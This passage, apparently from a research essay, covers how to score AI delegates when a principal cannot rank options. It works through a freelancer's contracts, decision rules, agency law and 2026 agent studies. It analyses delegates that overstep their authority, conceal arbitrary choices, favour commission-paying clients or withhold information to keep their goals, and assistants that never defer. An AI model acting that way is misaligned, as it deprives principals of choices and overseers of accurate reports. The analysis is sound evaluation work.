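The later ranking is better informed, since by then the freelancer knows what a flexibility of 30 is like, but the contract may also have shaped it. Suppose six months on A gets the freelancer used to the money and moves w to 0.65, while six months on B gets them used to free afternoons and moves w to 0.45. A beats B by 7.25 points at 0.65, and B beats A by 5.75 at 0.45. The delegate would get full marks whichever contract it signed, because its own choice would have produced the ranking used to score it. If the freelancer instead came to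 resent whatever they were missing, the delegate would fail either way.

A better choice is the ranking the freelancer would have formed before signing, given help that did not depend on which contract the delegate later signed. If the delegate could have shown them a typical month under each contract, the evaluator should use the ranking this would have produced, even if the delegate never showed it. If nothing short of a trial month would have helped, but the client wanted a signature by Friday, no such ranking was available. The evaluator should then keep the whole range of weights, as for an indeterminate preference, and report the freelancer's later view separately.

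The simple rule therefore needs one exception for preferences that the principal could not have formed in time and another for preferences that depend on which fair explanation the principal hears. If one fair explanation leads the freelancer to prefer A and another leads them to prefer B, neither ranking is a better standard than the other, so both should stay in the set.

Sometimes an explanation changes an existing preference instead of completing it. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) calls a preference a *refinement* of an earlier one if it adds rankings and keeps those already there. If the freelancer settles on a weight of 0.45 after seeing the calendars, that is a refinement, because it fits both recorded answers. A weight of 0.3 would not be, because it conflicts with the first answer. In that case,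 the interviewer should repeat the earlier questions, since the freelancer may have misunderstood flexibility from the start.

### Choosing when the gap stays open

A delegate that cannot close the gap must still sign a contract, and three common decision rules each pick a different one. For weights from 0.4 to 0.7, the table gives each contract's lowest utility, highest regret, and average regret if every weight is equally likely.

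| Contract | Lowest utility | Maximum regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0 | 9.0 | 2.08 |
| B | 54.5 | 10.5 | 2.83 |
| C | 52.4 | 7.8 | 4.78 |
| D | 48.0 | 17.0 | 10.08 |

A delegate that wants the best worst case signs B. One that maximises expected utility signs A, which is the same as minimising average regret. *Minimax regret*, the rule that Hyafil and Boutilier propose, picks the contract with the smallest maximum regret:

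MR(d, U) = max over u in U of R(d, u)

This rule picks C, although C leaves the freelancer at least 2.3 points worse off than the best contract at every weight. C's maximum loss is 7.8 points, only 1.2 less than A's. Signing A with probability 7/13 and B otherwise would do much better, with an average loss of at most 4.85 points at any weight.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) points out that the contract minimax regret picks can also depend on offers the delegate turns down. Without A, B's maximum regret would be 2.7 and C's 6.6, so the rule would pick B. Adding A makes the rule pick C, even though it would pick A if A and C were the only contracts. An evaluator who used the rule to define the right answer could find that a rejected offer had changed that answer.

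With only two contracts, minimax regret always picks the one with the higher utility at the midpoint of the range, here w = 0.55, because the difference between their utilities changes at a constant rate as w rises. The choice therefore depends on the arbitrary midpoint again.

Minimax regret is more useful for choosing questions. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) uses it to select comparisons that narrow the possible preferences until a recommendation is safe. For the freelancer, one answer about A and B reduces the smallest maximum regret from 7.8 to zero.

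This works only if the person has a ranking to report. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, assume that each participant has a true set of weights, and ask an average of about 40 questions. In their model, participants can answer that one outcome is better or that the two are equal, but not that they cannot rank them. One part of the method certifies the accuracy of the result based on the size of the remaining set of weights. If someone with an indeterminate preference had to pick an answer, that answer would shrink the set too, and the method would certify weights that the person does not have.

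Expected utility suits an unelicited preference when there is evidence about the likely weights, such as the choices of similar freelancers. Without such evidence, the result is fragile. A comes out ahead only because the average weight of 0.55 is just above the point where A and B are equal. If slightly lower weights were more likely, the delegate should sign B. When the preference is indeterminate, the freelancer has no single w, so it makes little sense to assign a probability to w being 0.45.

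Minimax regret has the same problem, so the delegate should instead pick either an undominated contract or a potentially optimal one. A and B meet both standards, but C is only undominated.

Troffaes gives a similar example in which a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. No other single option is better at every probability in the range, and this one has the best worst case. But choosing randomly between two of the other options, with the right odds, pays 2.4 on average however the coin lands. Troffaes concludes that perhaps the option paying 2.35 should not count as optimal. The coin toss between A and B rules out C in the same way.

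However, the coin toss leaves the freelancer with either A or B, not the average of the two. Someone who wants a reasonable amount of both pay and flexibility might prefer C to the gamble. A weighted average does not describe that person's preferences, so the set should include a utility function that makes C best, like the earlier one based on the rent and the school run. Potential optimality is the better standard once the evaluator has good reason to use weighted averages. Until then, it is safer to accept any undominated contract.

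### If every gap hides a ranking

Some philosophers would say that the experienced freelancer has a ranking too. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, argue that everyone has complete preferences. They say that preferring one thing to another is liking it more. On their view, if the freelancer doesn't like A and B equally, the freelancer must like one more, and so prefer it.

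The last step relies on a principle that Dorr and colleagues call Comparability and defend in a companion paper, *The case for comparability*. Roughly, if two things are not equally good, equally tasty or equally liked, one must be better, tastier or liked more. Much ordinary reasoning seems to depend on this. For example, if one cheese isn't as good as another, we conclude that the other is better. They also note that a natural way to say "prefer" in Mandarin, Hindi or Finnish uses words that mean "like more". They suggest that people who think they have found a gap are confusing the lack of a known preference with the lack of any preference.

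Forrester (2022) defends epistemicism about value in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, partly because the alternatives add structure to value that then needs explaining.

If the epistemicist view is right, there can be a loss even when preferences are indeterminate. Suppose the delegate signs B for the experienced freelancer, whose answers leave a range of 0.5–0.6. If there is no ranking, there is no single loss to report. But on the epistemicist view, the freelancer lost an exact amount, between 0 and 4 points, that no interview could reveal. The evaluator should then describe the loss as unknowable instead of reporting that there was none.

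Epistemicism also makes it meaningful again to assign probabilities to the weights. If every weight from 0.5 to 0.6 is equally likely, the expected loss is 0.48 points for A and 1.23 for B, so an epistemicist evaluator might give B a lower score. But it is hard to see what evidence could support those probabilities if nothing the freelancer says or does reveals the true weight. A's advantage again comes from the midpoint, so the evaluator should keep the range and treat A and B alike. Epistemicism does not affect the conduct score, because the delegate could not have discovered the ranking.

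An evaluator can also avoid the argument by defining preferences in terms of choices. Dorr and colleagues recognise that such a definition can conflict with theirs, but doubt that "prefer" has any ordinary meaning so closely tied to behaviour. They may be right about the word, but an evaluator needs to judge how well a delegate served someone, and a ranking that never affects that person's choices or judgments is little help with that.

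### Who comes out worst

People who compare many delegates usually want one number for each, but there is no neutral way to turn a range into a number. Burone and Decancq show how much the choice of method can matter in a study of well-being. In 2022 they asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with imaginary ones that had perfect health and social relations but less money. The survey adjusted the imaginary income after each answer, for up to ten rounds, to find the income at which the two lives would be equally good. This *equivalent income* was the measure of a person's well-being.

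Participants could also answer "Don't know", which ended the questions and left a range of possible equivalent incomes. At least one such answer came from 26% of people. Burone and Decancq turned each range into a number by giving its upper end a weight α:

well-being = (1 − α) × lower end + α × upper end

They prove that any measure meeting four conditions must have this form. The proof relies heavily on one condition, which already assumes a constant trade-off between the two ends. The conditions don't determine what α should be.

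The choice of α changed who counted as badly off. When Burone and Decancq ranked people by the upper ends of their ranges instead of the lower ends, only 42% of the bottom tenth stayed there, and about 11% moved to the top tenth. The share of the worst-off group who had answered "Don't know" fell from 65% with the lower ends to 20% with the upper ends, and the group's average monthly income fell from €1,606 to €1,075, compared with €1,798 for the whole sample. Using the lower ends gave priority mainly to people with wide ranges, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

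Some of those ranges were probably wide because the questions stopped after a "Don't know". Someone who gave that answer in the first round, when the imaginary income was half their own, got a range from zero to their full income, but they might easily have rejected a life on a tenth of their income if asked. Burone and Decancq acknowledge that their ranges can be wider than the true ones. Widening a range this way is the same mistake as widening the scoring set for an unelicited preference, and here it can move people into the worst-off group.

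The same problem arises in scoring delegates. Suppose one delegate certainly lost its principal 5 points, while another signed A for a freelancer whose weight could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, so the loss is between 0 and 9. The second delegate looks worse if the evaluator assumes the largest loss and better if the evaluator assumes the smallest. In a weighted average of the two, the order changes when the smallest loss gets more than 4/9 of the weight. Always assuming the largest loss would penalise delegates whose principals are hard to interview, while always assuming the smallest would reward delegates for leaving questions unasked. Burone and Decancq similarly worry that people might exaggerate their indecision if wide ranges gave them priority.

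### Reporting a score when the label is uncertain

Interviews often leave the cause of a gap uncertain, so the evaluator should report what each possible cause would imply. For the original range of weights, the results are:

| Contract signed | Loss if the freelancer's weight turns out to be 0.45 | Loss if a ranking exists but nobody knows it | Result if there is no ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.75 | 0 to 9 | Potentially optimal |
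| B | 0 | 0 to 10.5 | Potentially optimal |
| C | 5.05 | 2.3 to 7.8 | Undominated but never best |
| D | 7.75 | 7.3 to 17 | Dominated by B |

The evaluator may also have a view about how likely each cause is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the freelancer had a ranking of A and B and would have stated it if asked. Asking was then worth about 0.3 × 2.08, or 0.62 points, which the evaluator can weigh against the burden of a question when judging the delegate's conduct. The expected loss from signing A without asking is also 0.62 points, but this number is less useful as an outcome score. If the freelancer had a ranking, the loss averages 2.08 points and could be as high as 9. If not, there is no single loss to average, and an evaluator who counts it as zero should say so.

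Signing D was worse than signing B under all of these assumptions, whatever the cause of the gap. Signing C was better than signing A if the weight is 0.45, but worse if there is no ranking and weighted averages are the right standard. The evaluator should therefore not rank C against A until it knows more.

Burone and Decancq use a similar test, which ranks one person above another only if the order is the same for every value of α. They could still rank about 88% of pairs in their data, so avoiding an arbitrary value of α need not leave most comparisons open. If a benchmark must rank every delegate, its developers should publish the results for several values of α so readers can see which positions depend on the choice. As a compromise, Burone and Decancq also suggest requiring agreement only over a narrower range of values, such as 0.25 to 0.5.

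The evaluator can sometimes replace a range with a single loss by asking the freelancer after the negotiation. It should ask before the freelancer learns which contract the delegate signed, since people tend to like an option more once they have it. If the freelancer immediately answers "B" and cites the late hours at the agency, the gap was unelicited and signing A was a mistake. If the freelancer still cannot rank the contracts, the evaluator should keep the range in the outcome score and use the conduct score to account for any easy question the delegate failed to ask.

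## Whether to penalise a delegate for settling an open question

The experienced freelancer still cannot rank contract A (pay 80, flexibility 30) against contract B (pay 50, flexibility 65), and the answers on record allow any weight on pay, w, from 0.5 to 0.6. Each contract is best for some weights in that range, so a delegate that signs either one loses nothing on its outcome score. But it has settled a question its principal left open, and the evaluator must decide whether that should lower its conduct score.

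### Somebody has to choose

Sen's 1997 paper on tentative and assertive incompleteness also gives a good reason not to penalise the delegate. People often have to act before they have finished judging, and some judgments are never finished. Sen therefore separates *optimising*, which means choosing an option at least as good as every other, from *maximising*, which only means choosing an option that no other beats. His example is the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better. If the donkey could not rank the haystacks, neither was optimal, but eating from either would have been maximising because both were better than starving.

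If offers A and B both lapse, the freelancer can still take contract D (pay 45, flexibility 55). But at every weight from 0.5 to 0.6, D scores at least 5 points below A and at least 7 below B. A delegate that lets the deadline pass to avoid choosing between A and B therefore still makes a bad choice for its principal.

Courts have sometimes refused to treat inaction as safe. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court describes a New Zealand case in which a bank refused a payment its customer had ordered. The bank reasonably believed that paying would assist a breach of trust, but it had no evidence of actual wrongdoing, and New Zealand's Supreme Court held that reasonable belief was no defence. The comparison is loose because the bank, unlike the delegate, had a clear instruction.

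The freelancer also has no specific complaint. Objecting that the delegate should have signed B instead of A requires a weight below about 0.54, which the freelancer does not have after a month of thought. If the delegate had signed D, the freelancer could correctly object that B was better at every weight.

Penalising delegates for every gap they settle would also encourage them to ask about everything or let good offers lapse. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that hands every difficult trade-off back to the driver, which would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car.

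Some principals leave gaps on purpose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals people give AI systems with contracts, which rarely cover every situation. Many gaps are oversights, but people also leave terms open because working out every case would take more effort than it is worth, or because they expect someone better informed to fill them in later. A freelancer who hired a delegate to avoid comparing contracts has left this kind of gap, and the delegate is only doing its job by filling it.

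But the same list includes a reason to penalise the delegate. People sometimes leave a term open because they plan to renegotiate it themselves once they know more. "Find me a good contract" could mean "you choose" or "come back to me when you have some offers".

### Picking is not the same as deciding

If the freelancer meant "come back to me", the delegate has taken away the freelancer's chance to resolve the choice, even though the contract is a good one. People facing a hard choice can sometimes form a preference by reconsidering what matters to them, without learning any new facts. Wang calls this *resolving* the choice. Someone who tosses a coin or applies a fixed formula has only *picked*, because they end up with an option but still have no preference.

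Wang's main example of a choice that calls for resolving is Sartre's student, who is torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If he thought it through and joined, he would make himself into a somewhat different person, which a coin toss would not do. Choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday can be hard in the same formal sense, but an arbitrary pick seems appropriate there. Most contracts probably fall between the two, with a three-week job closer to the holiday and a two-year contract that decides who collects the children from school closer to the student's choice.

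According to Wang, AI agents can pick but cannot resolve, because no known technology lets them revise their own objectives as people do. Wang calls this the *Resolution Problem*. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but only within a framework and for purposes that their designers chose. Wang is unsure whether anyone should try to remove this limit. An agent that could change its objectives might drift from human objectives and be harder to interpret, and people may want to make some trade-offs between values themselves.

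A delegate would face the same problem even if the technology existed. If the delegate deliberated at length and came to care more about free afternoons than about money, the freelancer would still have no preference between A and B. However carefully the delegate reasons about pay and flexibility, a conclusion in favour of A is a pick, and the delegate should not report it as the freelancer's considered view.

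This gives the delegate a reason to ask. The usual formula for the value of a question leaves this reason out because it counts only what the delegate would learn about the freelancer's preferences. But a freelancer who cannot say which contract is better can still tell the delegate which one to sign. They might even commit, in Chang's sense, to being home by four, and so create the missing preference.

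The points at risk also don't measure how much the choice matters. On this range, the freelancer loses at most 2.5 points if the delegate signs A and at most 4 if it signs B. These figures are small because large gains and losses nearly cancel out. Under either contract, the freelancer gives up 30 points of pay or 35 of flexibility, and many people would want a say in that.

Others, like Sophie in Arlegi and colleagues' example, would prefer to be spared the choice. The delegate can avoid guessing by asking at the start whether it should pick a deal, come back to the person or toss a coin when they can't rank two deals. Most people could probably answer that even about contracts they can't rank, and the answer would cover every later case.

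A delegate can also leave the choice with the principal by waiting, which sometimes has no downside. If both offers stand until Friday, a delegate that signs on Monday deprives the freelancer of four days in which they might have called someone who knows one of the clients. The delegate needs a reason to sign early, such as a risk that one of the clients will withdraw.

### Noticing that a question is open

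A delegate can hand a choice back only if it notices that the choice is open. Wang argues that current AI agents cannot notice this, and calls the problem the *Identification Problem*. The argument concerns agents designed as optimisers with several objectives, such as a car's planning software, which trades safety against comfort and progress. Such agents can combine their objectives in two ways.

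*Scalarised optimisation* multiplies each objective by a weight and adds up the results, as an evaluator does by fixing w at 0.55. Every pair of options is then either ranked or exactly tied, so the ranking has no gaps.

*Pareto optimisation* keeps every option that could not be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Among the four contracts, it drops D and keeps A, B and C. But C (pay 62, flexibility 46) scores lower than both A and B at every weight the freelancer's answers allow, so choosing between C and A is not hard, even though both are kept. Pareto optimisation would also keep two contracts that the freelancer considered exactly equal. It therefore cannot distinguish a gap from a tie or from a clear preference.

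Wang expects this to cause three problems. Alignment methods that need exact weights will have none to use when no exact weights are correct. People may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, much as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had settled his dilemma in a moment. And agents that learn from people's choices will misread them, because the same choice can have different explanations. Someone who books a trip to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily or come to prefer it after some thought.

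Measuring a model's uncertainty does not solve the problem either, because a model that gives A and B equal probability might lack information or have found them equally good. Wang adds that language models are only playing the part of a decision-maker when they discuss such choices, and that no study has shown them distinguishing incomparable options from equal or uncertain ones.

This seems too pessimistic about delegates. A delegate only has to notice that the freelancer's answers do not rank A and B, which it can do without finding the choice hard itself. One comparison at each end of the range is enough. These comparisons will not show *why* the ranking is missing, but they give the delegate enough reason to ask.

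Wang's own proposal works similarly. It is an *ensemble*, a group of models that vote, each with slightly different weights. The agent prefers an option if all the models favour it, is indifferent if they all score the options as equal, and faces a hard choice if they disagree. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking.

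Most ensembles decide by majority vote or averaging, but Wang's requires unanimity. With models at weights of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, the first ranks B higher and the other two rank A higher. An agent that followed the majority would sign A and hide the disagreement, whereas the unanimity rule makes it stop. Raising A's pay by one point still leaves the vote split two to one, as the small-improvement test requires.

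Wang has not built the ensemble and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. Someone would also have to choose the weights. If they are too far apart, nearly every choice will count as hard, and if they are too close together, almost none will.

A more serious limitation is that the models can disagree for more than one reason. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from *robust optimisation*, which assumes that one set of weights is correct but unknown. The same distinction separates the whole-set reading of a scoring set from the candidate reading, and the delegate cannot tell from the votes alone which reading applies. Models spread over the original range, from 0.4 to 0.7, would disagree about A and B even for the freelancer who quit an agency over its late hours and would choose B at once. The delegate should therefore respond to a split vote by asking before it calls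 the choice hard.

### How forced answers teach an assistant not to ask

The way an interviewer collects preferences can also affect whether a delegate ever hands a choice back. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study this with an *assistance game*. An assistant tries to maximise a person's utility, which it has to learn from the person's choices. It can then carry out a new plan, leave things as they are, or defer, in which case the person either accepts the plan or blocks it.

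Deferring is always optimal when the assistant is uncertain about the person's utility and the person never makes mistakes, because the person will choose the better option. When the assistant is certain and the person sometimes makes mistakes, deferring is never optimal, because the person can only agree with the assistant or make things worse. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulated games in which the assistant learned from 30 noisy choices. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

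Now suppose the person never slips but has two utility functions, and the interviewer does not accept "I cannot rank these" as an answer. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the person then takes a weighted average of the two functions, using a weight that varies a little from one question to the next. If the freelancer's two functions are pay and flexibility, the chance of choosing contract x over contract y is approximately

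Φ( (U(x) − U(y)) / (τ × |Δpay − Δflexibility|) )

Here U is utility at the average weight, τ is the standard deviation of the weight, and the two Δs are x's pay minus y's and x's flexibility minus y's. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability.

Suppose the weight averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A scores 57.5 and B scores 56.75. A is 30 points higher on pay and 35 points lower on flexibility. The formula gives 0.75 ÷ (0.03 × 65), or about 0.38, so the freelancer chooses A about 65% of the time and B about 35%. The answers are erratic only where there is a real trade-off, so between B and D the freelancer chooses B practically every time.

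If the assistant is certain that the weight is 0.55, it will treat every choice of B over A as a mistake. It estimates that signing A is worth 57.5 points, and that letting the freelancer decide is worth only 57.24 because the freelancer would choose B 35% of the time. It therefore signs A without asking, although the freelancer has never made a mistake. The freelancer appears unreliable because the interviewer refused to accept "I cannot rank these" as an answer.

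The argument needs both conditions. An assistant that allows for uncertainty about the freelancer's utility may still defer after forced answers, depending on how large the uncertainty is. The result also depends on how people answer when forced. Someone who always names the better-paid contract would look perfectly reliable, and an assistant certain of its estimate would then have no reason to prefer acting alone.

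Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let people say that options are incomparable. They prove that deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is then never dominated. Acting alone may also be undominated, so the assistant can defer but often doesn't have to. The researchers expect it to defer more often in practice, since two utility functions are harder to learn than one.

They also find that if every message is penalised, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who never makes mistakes. They advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise messages. Evaluators could follow this advice and still penalise some questions. They might deduct marks for a question about D, which the record already answers, but not for one about A and B.

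### Agency law on unclear instructions

Courts have developed rules about when to blame human agents who act on unclear instructions. The classic English case is the House of Lords' *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872). A merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could get only about 400 tons within the price limit and shipped that amount, but the merchant refused to accept it. The Lords found for the agents because the order was ambiguous and the agents had acted in good faith on a reasonable reading of it.

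The UK Supreme Court has restated the rule that an agent does not breach its contract by acting on an honest and reasonable interpretation of an instruction. But it must also be reasonable for the agent to rely on that interpretation. The court quotes a 1983 judgment by Robert Goff, who said that when an ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", it may well be right for the agent to seek clarification before acting, "if time permits", especially given modern means of communication. An AI delegate can send a message within seconds, so slow communications are rarely an excuse for not asking, although the principal may be asleep or on a plane.

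In *Hilton v Westminster Bank*, a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. In 1926 the Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked whether the number was a mistake. The House of Lords reversed the decision on the facts, without questioning the duty to take care. If senior judges can disagree about whether an ambiguity was obvious enough to ask about, evaluators will disagree about some gaps too, so they should keep large penalties for the clear cases.

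The Supreme Court also explains that the duty of reasonable care applies only where a contract leaves the agent some latitude. If the contract specifies exactly what the agent must achieve, failing to achieve it is a breach, however careful the agent was. An evaluator can use the same division to decide when to score outcomes and when to score conduct. The freelancer's answers rule out D whenever B is available, so a delegate that then signs D has failed, even if it worked carefully. The answers leave the choice between A and B open, so the evaluator should judge that choice by the delegate's care.

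Before asking whether an agent took care, one can ask whether it had authority to choose. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a set of American teaching materials, reprints the rule on *actual authority* from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has asked for or implied, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. This depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words and objectives when it acts. Unless the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, it should read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, taking account of the context and its duty of loyalty. If it does know, that meaning counts.

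Someone hired to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol on the principal's behalf but not a games console. In another of the book's examples, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit cheques. One cheque has a printed condition on the back that endorsing it releases all claims against the payer. The manager believes she isn't authorised to make agreements of that kind. Under the Restatement's test, she probably has no authority to give up the claims, even though she has authority to deposit cheques. A delegate that is allowed to accept contracts could face the same problem with a clause that gives away the freelancer's unused drafts.

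Context also fills many gaps that nobody would call open questions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a contract to buy peas that has no term covering rotten ones. The buyer does not have to pay for rotten peas, and no one needs to ask. Similarly, a freelancer does not need to tell the delegate that the client must exist.

These rules suit unelicited preferences better than indeterminate ones. In *Ireland v. Livingston*, the instruction could carry more than one meaning, and the merchant presumably had one of them in mind. The experienced freelancer has no hidden ranking of A and B for the delegate to misread. But the freelancer may well have had a view about who should choose, so the delegate can still misread its own authority. The instruction "Use your own judgment about pay and hours" settles who should choose, though the freelancer still has no ranking of A and B.

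### Swaps that add up to a loss

An arbitrary pick is less serious if the freelancer can cancel the contract. But cancellation also lets the delegate choose again, and a series of choices can cause harm that no single choice would.

Suppose the delegate signs A, which either side can end with a week's notice. B's client is still looking for someone, so the delegate swaps A for B. A third client then offers contract E, with pay 78 and flexibility 29, and the delegate swaps B for E.

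| Contract | Pay | Flexibility | Utility | at w = 0.5 | at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 30 + 50w | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| B | 50 | 65 | 65 − 15w | 57.5 | 56.0 |
| E | 78 | 29 | 29 + 49w | 53.5 | 58.4 |

The freelancer's answers do not rank A against B or B against E, so an evaluator who checks each swap separately will find nothing wrong. Yet E has less pay and less flexibility than A, and the freelancer ends up 1 + w points worse off, which is between 1.5 and 1.6 points on this range.

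The freelancer who turned down A+ on Monday and took A on Tuesday lost a point of pay in the same way. A delegate can repeat the pattern much faster than a person, and the other party may notice. If each new version of either contract offers 2 points less pay and 1 point less flexibility than the last, every swap still looks acceptable. After ten swaps, the freelancer would have a contract with pay 70 and flexibility 25, which is 7.5 to 8 points worse than A.

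The delegate can prevent this by remembering its earlier choices. Before each swap, it should compare the new contract with every contract it has held or turned down and every one still available. E is worse than A at every weight, so the delegate keeps B. It gives up nothing, since E was not better than B across the range. If B's client goes bankrupt and E is the best contract left, the delegate should take E, and the loss is bad luck.

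Checking for dominance will not catch every loss of this kind. If the third client offered pay 70 and flexibility 41 instead, A would not dominate the new contract, which would be ahead by 55.5 to 55 at w = 0.5. But A would beat it at weights above about 0.52, and B would beat it at weights below about 0.55, so the delegate would have given up something better whatever the weight. If weighted averages are the right standard, the new contract should be the best, at some weight, of everything the delegate has held or turned down.

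The delegate could also repair this by acting as though its first swap had revealed a weight. Trading A for B makes sense only if w is at most 7/13, or about 0.54, and at those weights B beats both of the third client's offers. This keeps the delegate consistent, but the bound must stay out of the preference record because it comes from the delegate's own arbitrary choice. If an evaluator mistook it for one of the freelancer's answers, the evaluator would wrongly rule out A.

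Benavoli and colleagues' model with several utility functions has a simpler safeguard, in which the person keeps the current arrangement unless the new one is better. A delegate following this rule would never have left A. But the rule doesn't help a freelancer who has no contract yet, and it would keep someone in the contract with pay 70 and flexibility 41 even though, at every weight, either A or B is better.

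Any of these repairs requires a record, kept for the whole job, of what has been given up. If different delegates handle the two swaps, or the same delegate starts afresh each day, whoever makes the later swap has to see what was given up earlier. The evaluator needs the same record, and should compare the final contract with everything the delegate could have kept.

### Telling the principal

Suppose the delegate signs A and reports that it has found the best contract available. The freelancer will reasonably conclude that A was better than the alternatives, and will not know there was anything to object to. An honest report could also be short: "I signed A. B was also available, and nothing you told me ranks one above the other, so I tossed a coin. You can cancel until Friday."

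The High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906) shows how disclosure can help settle who made a decision. The court applied *Ireland v. Livingston* to a document that required the principals' approval for contracts. One could reasonably read the document as letting the agents make provisional contracts, which would bind the principals unless they gave notice that they would not perform them. If the other side had relied on that reading, a jury could infer the principals' assent from their failure to object within a reasonable time.

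A delegate could work the same way, signing a contract provisionally and giving the freelancer a few days to object. But silence is good evidence of assent only if the freelancer knew what they could object to. A freelancer who doesn't reply to "I signed A" has not approved the choice of A over B, because they may not know that B was on offer.

Disclosure also lets the evaluator look for patterns that no single contract would reveal. Wang notes that randomising partly releases an agent from accountability, since the result no longer depends on the agent's internal state. One advantage is that a delegate that randomises cannot favour clients that pay its developer a commission. If a delegate settled 100 gaps at its own discretion and chose such clients in 90 of them, it would deserve a penalty for disloyalty even if every contract was undominated.

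A delegate that settles an open question without telling its principal should therefore lose marks even when the deal is good. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a system that expects people to rewrite its goals could withhold information to keep the goals it has. A delegate that expects its principal to overrule it may have a similar incentive to say nothing. For minor choices, the penalty can be small and a weekly summary would be enough. When a contract is hard to undo, the delegate should ask the freelancer before agreeing to it.

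### When to take marks off

A later interview may show the evaluator that a gap was indeterminate, but the delegate probably couldn't tell it from an unelicited preference when it signed. A delegate that skipped an easy question about an important contract risked its principal's interests, and it should lose some marks even if the principal turns out to have had no preference between the options.

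The evaluator can base the penalty for skipping a question on the value of asking it, but has no similar formula for penalising a delegate that makes a choice belonging to the principal. The evaluator has to set this second penalty by judgment, and should publish it before the delegates start work so that their developers know what to expect.

In the table, "general" authority means that the principal asked the delegate to find and sign a contract without saying who should settle open questions. The penalties apply only to undominated deals, because signing a dominated deal when a better one is available already counts as a bad outcome. Penalties add up, so a delegate that skips an important question and then conceals its choice loses marks for both.

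| Kind of gap | Chance to ask | Reversible | Stakes | Authority | Told the principal | Effect on conduct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unelicited | Yes | No | High | General | Yes | Large penalty for not asking |
| Unelicited | Yes | Yes | Low | General | Yes | Little or none, if asking would have been more trouble than it was worth |
| Unelicited | No | Either | Any | General | Yes | None for a reasonable guess |
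| Unformed | Yes, with time to explain | No | High | General | Yes | Large penalty for not offering the explanation |
| Unformed | Yes, but too late to form a view | Yes | High | General | Yes | Penalty for not asking which contract to sign, smaller because the principal can still cancel |
| Indeterminate | Yes | No | High | General | Yes | Penalty for taking a choice that was probably the principal's |
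| Indeterminate | Yes | Either | Any | Permission to pick | Yes | None |
| Indeterminate | No | Either | Any | General | Yes | None |
| Indeterminate | No | Yes | Low | General | No | Small penalty for silence |
| Any | Either | Either | Any | Principal reserved the choice | Either | Large penalty, even if the offers would otherwise have lapsed |
| Any, in a series of swaps | Either | Yes | Any | General | Either | Penalty for forgetting a better contract it gave up, in addition to the loss on the outcome score |

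## How current AI agents and benchmarks treat missing preferences

When the record does not rank contract A against contract B, a delegate can ask the freelancer, state an assumption and carry on, or carry on without noticing the gap. In 2026 several research teams measured how often agents do each of these. Most of the agents did research, office work or shopping, but they faced the same three options.

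### Asking, assuming and not noticing

The most direct count comes from *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Wen and colleagues collected 176 cases in which junior researchers had reworded a question to add a detail missing from their first attempt. The missing detail was most often the scope of the question, such as a place or period (45% of cases), followed by a technical term (37%) and what the person wanted from the answer, such as criteria for a comparison (33%). Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and recorded how three agents responded. The table shows the range of results across three sets of questions when every kind of detail was removed.

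| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When only the user's preferences were missing, GPT-5.4 asked in at most about 2% of runs, and the other two never asked. Missing preferences usually did little harm to the answers, but removing every kind of detail lowered scores by 26% to 65%. The reports cited sources as accurately as before, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect a problem. In one case, a question about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the tonsillectomy. DR Tulu wrote largely about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

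In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the worst gaps, which would bias the comparison against stated assumptions. A delegate also has a separate reason to state an assumption, since the principal can then correct it before the delegate signs.

Agents seem to notice a missing goal more readily than a missing constraint. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions or transcribing audio, with six incomplete versions of each. Each version leaves the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or unstated. Huang and colleagues ran five models with each of four *harnesses* (the software that manages a model's tools and instructions), totaling 20,160 runs.

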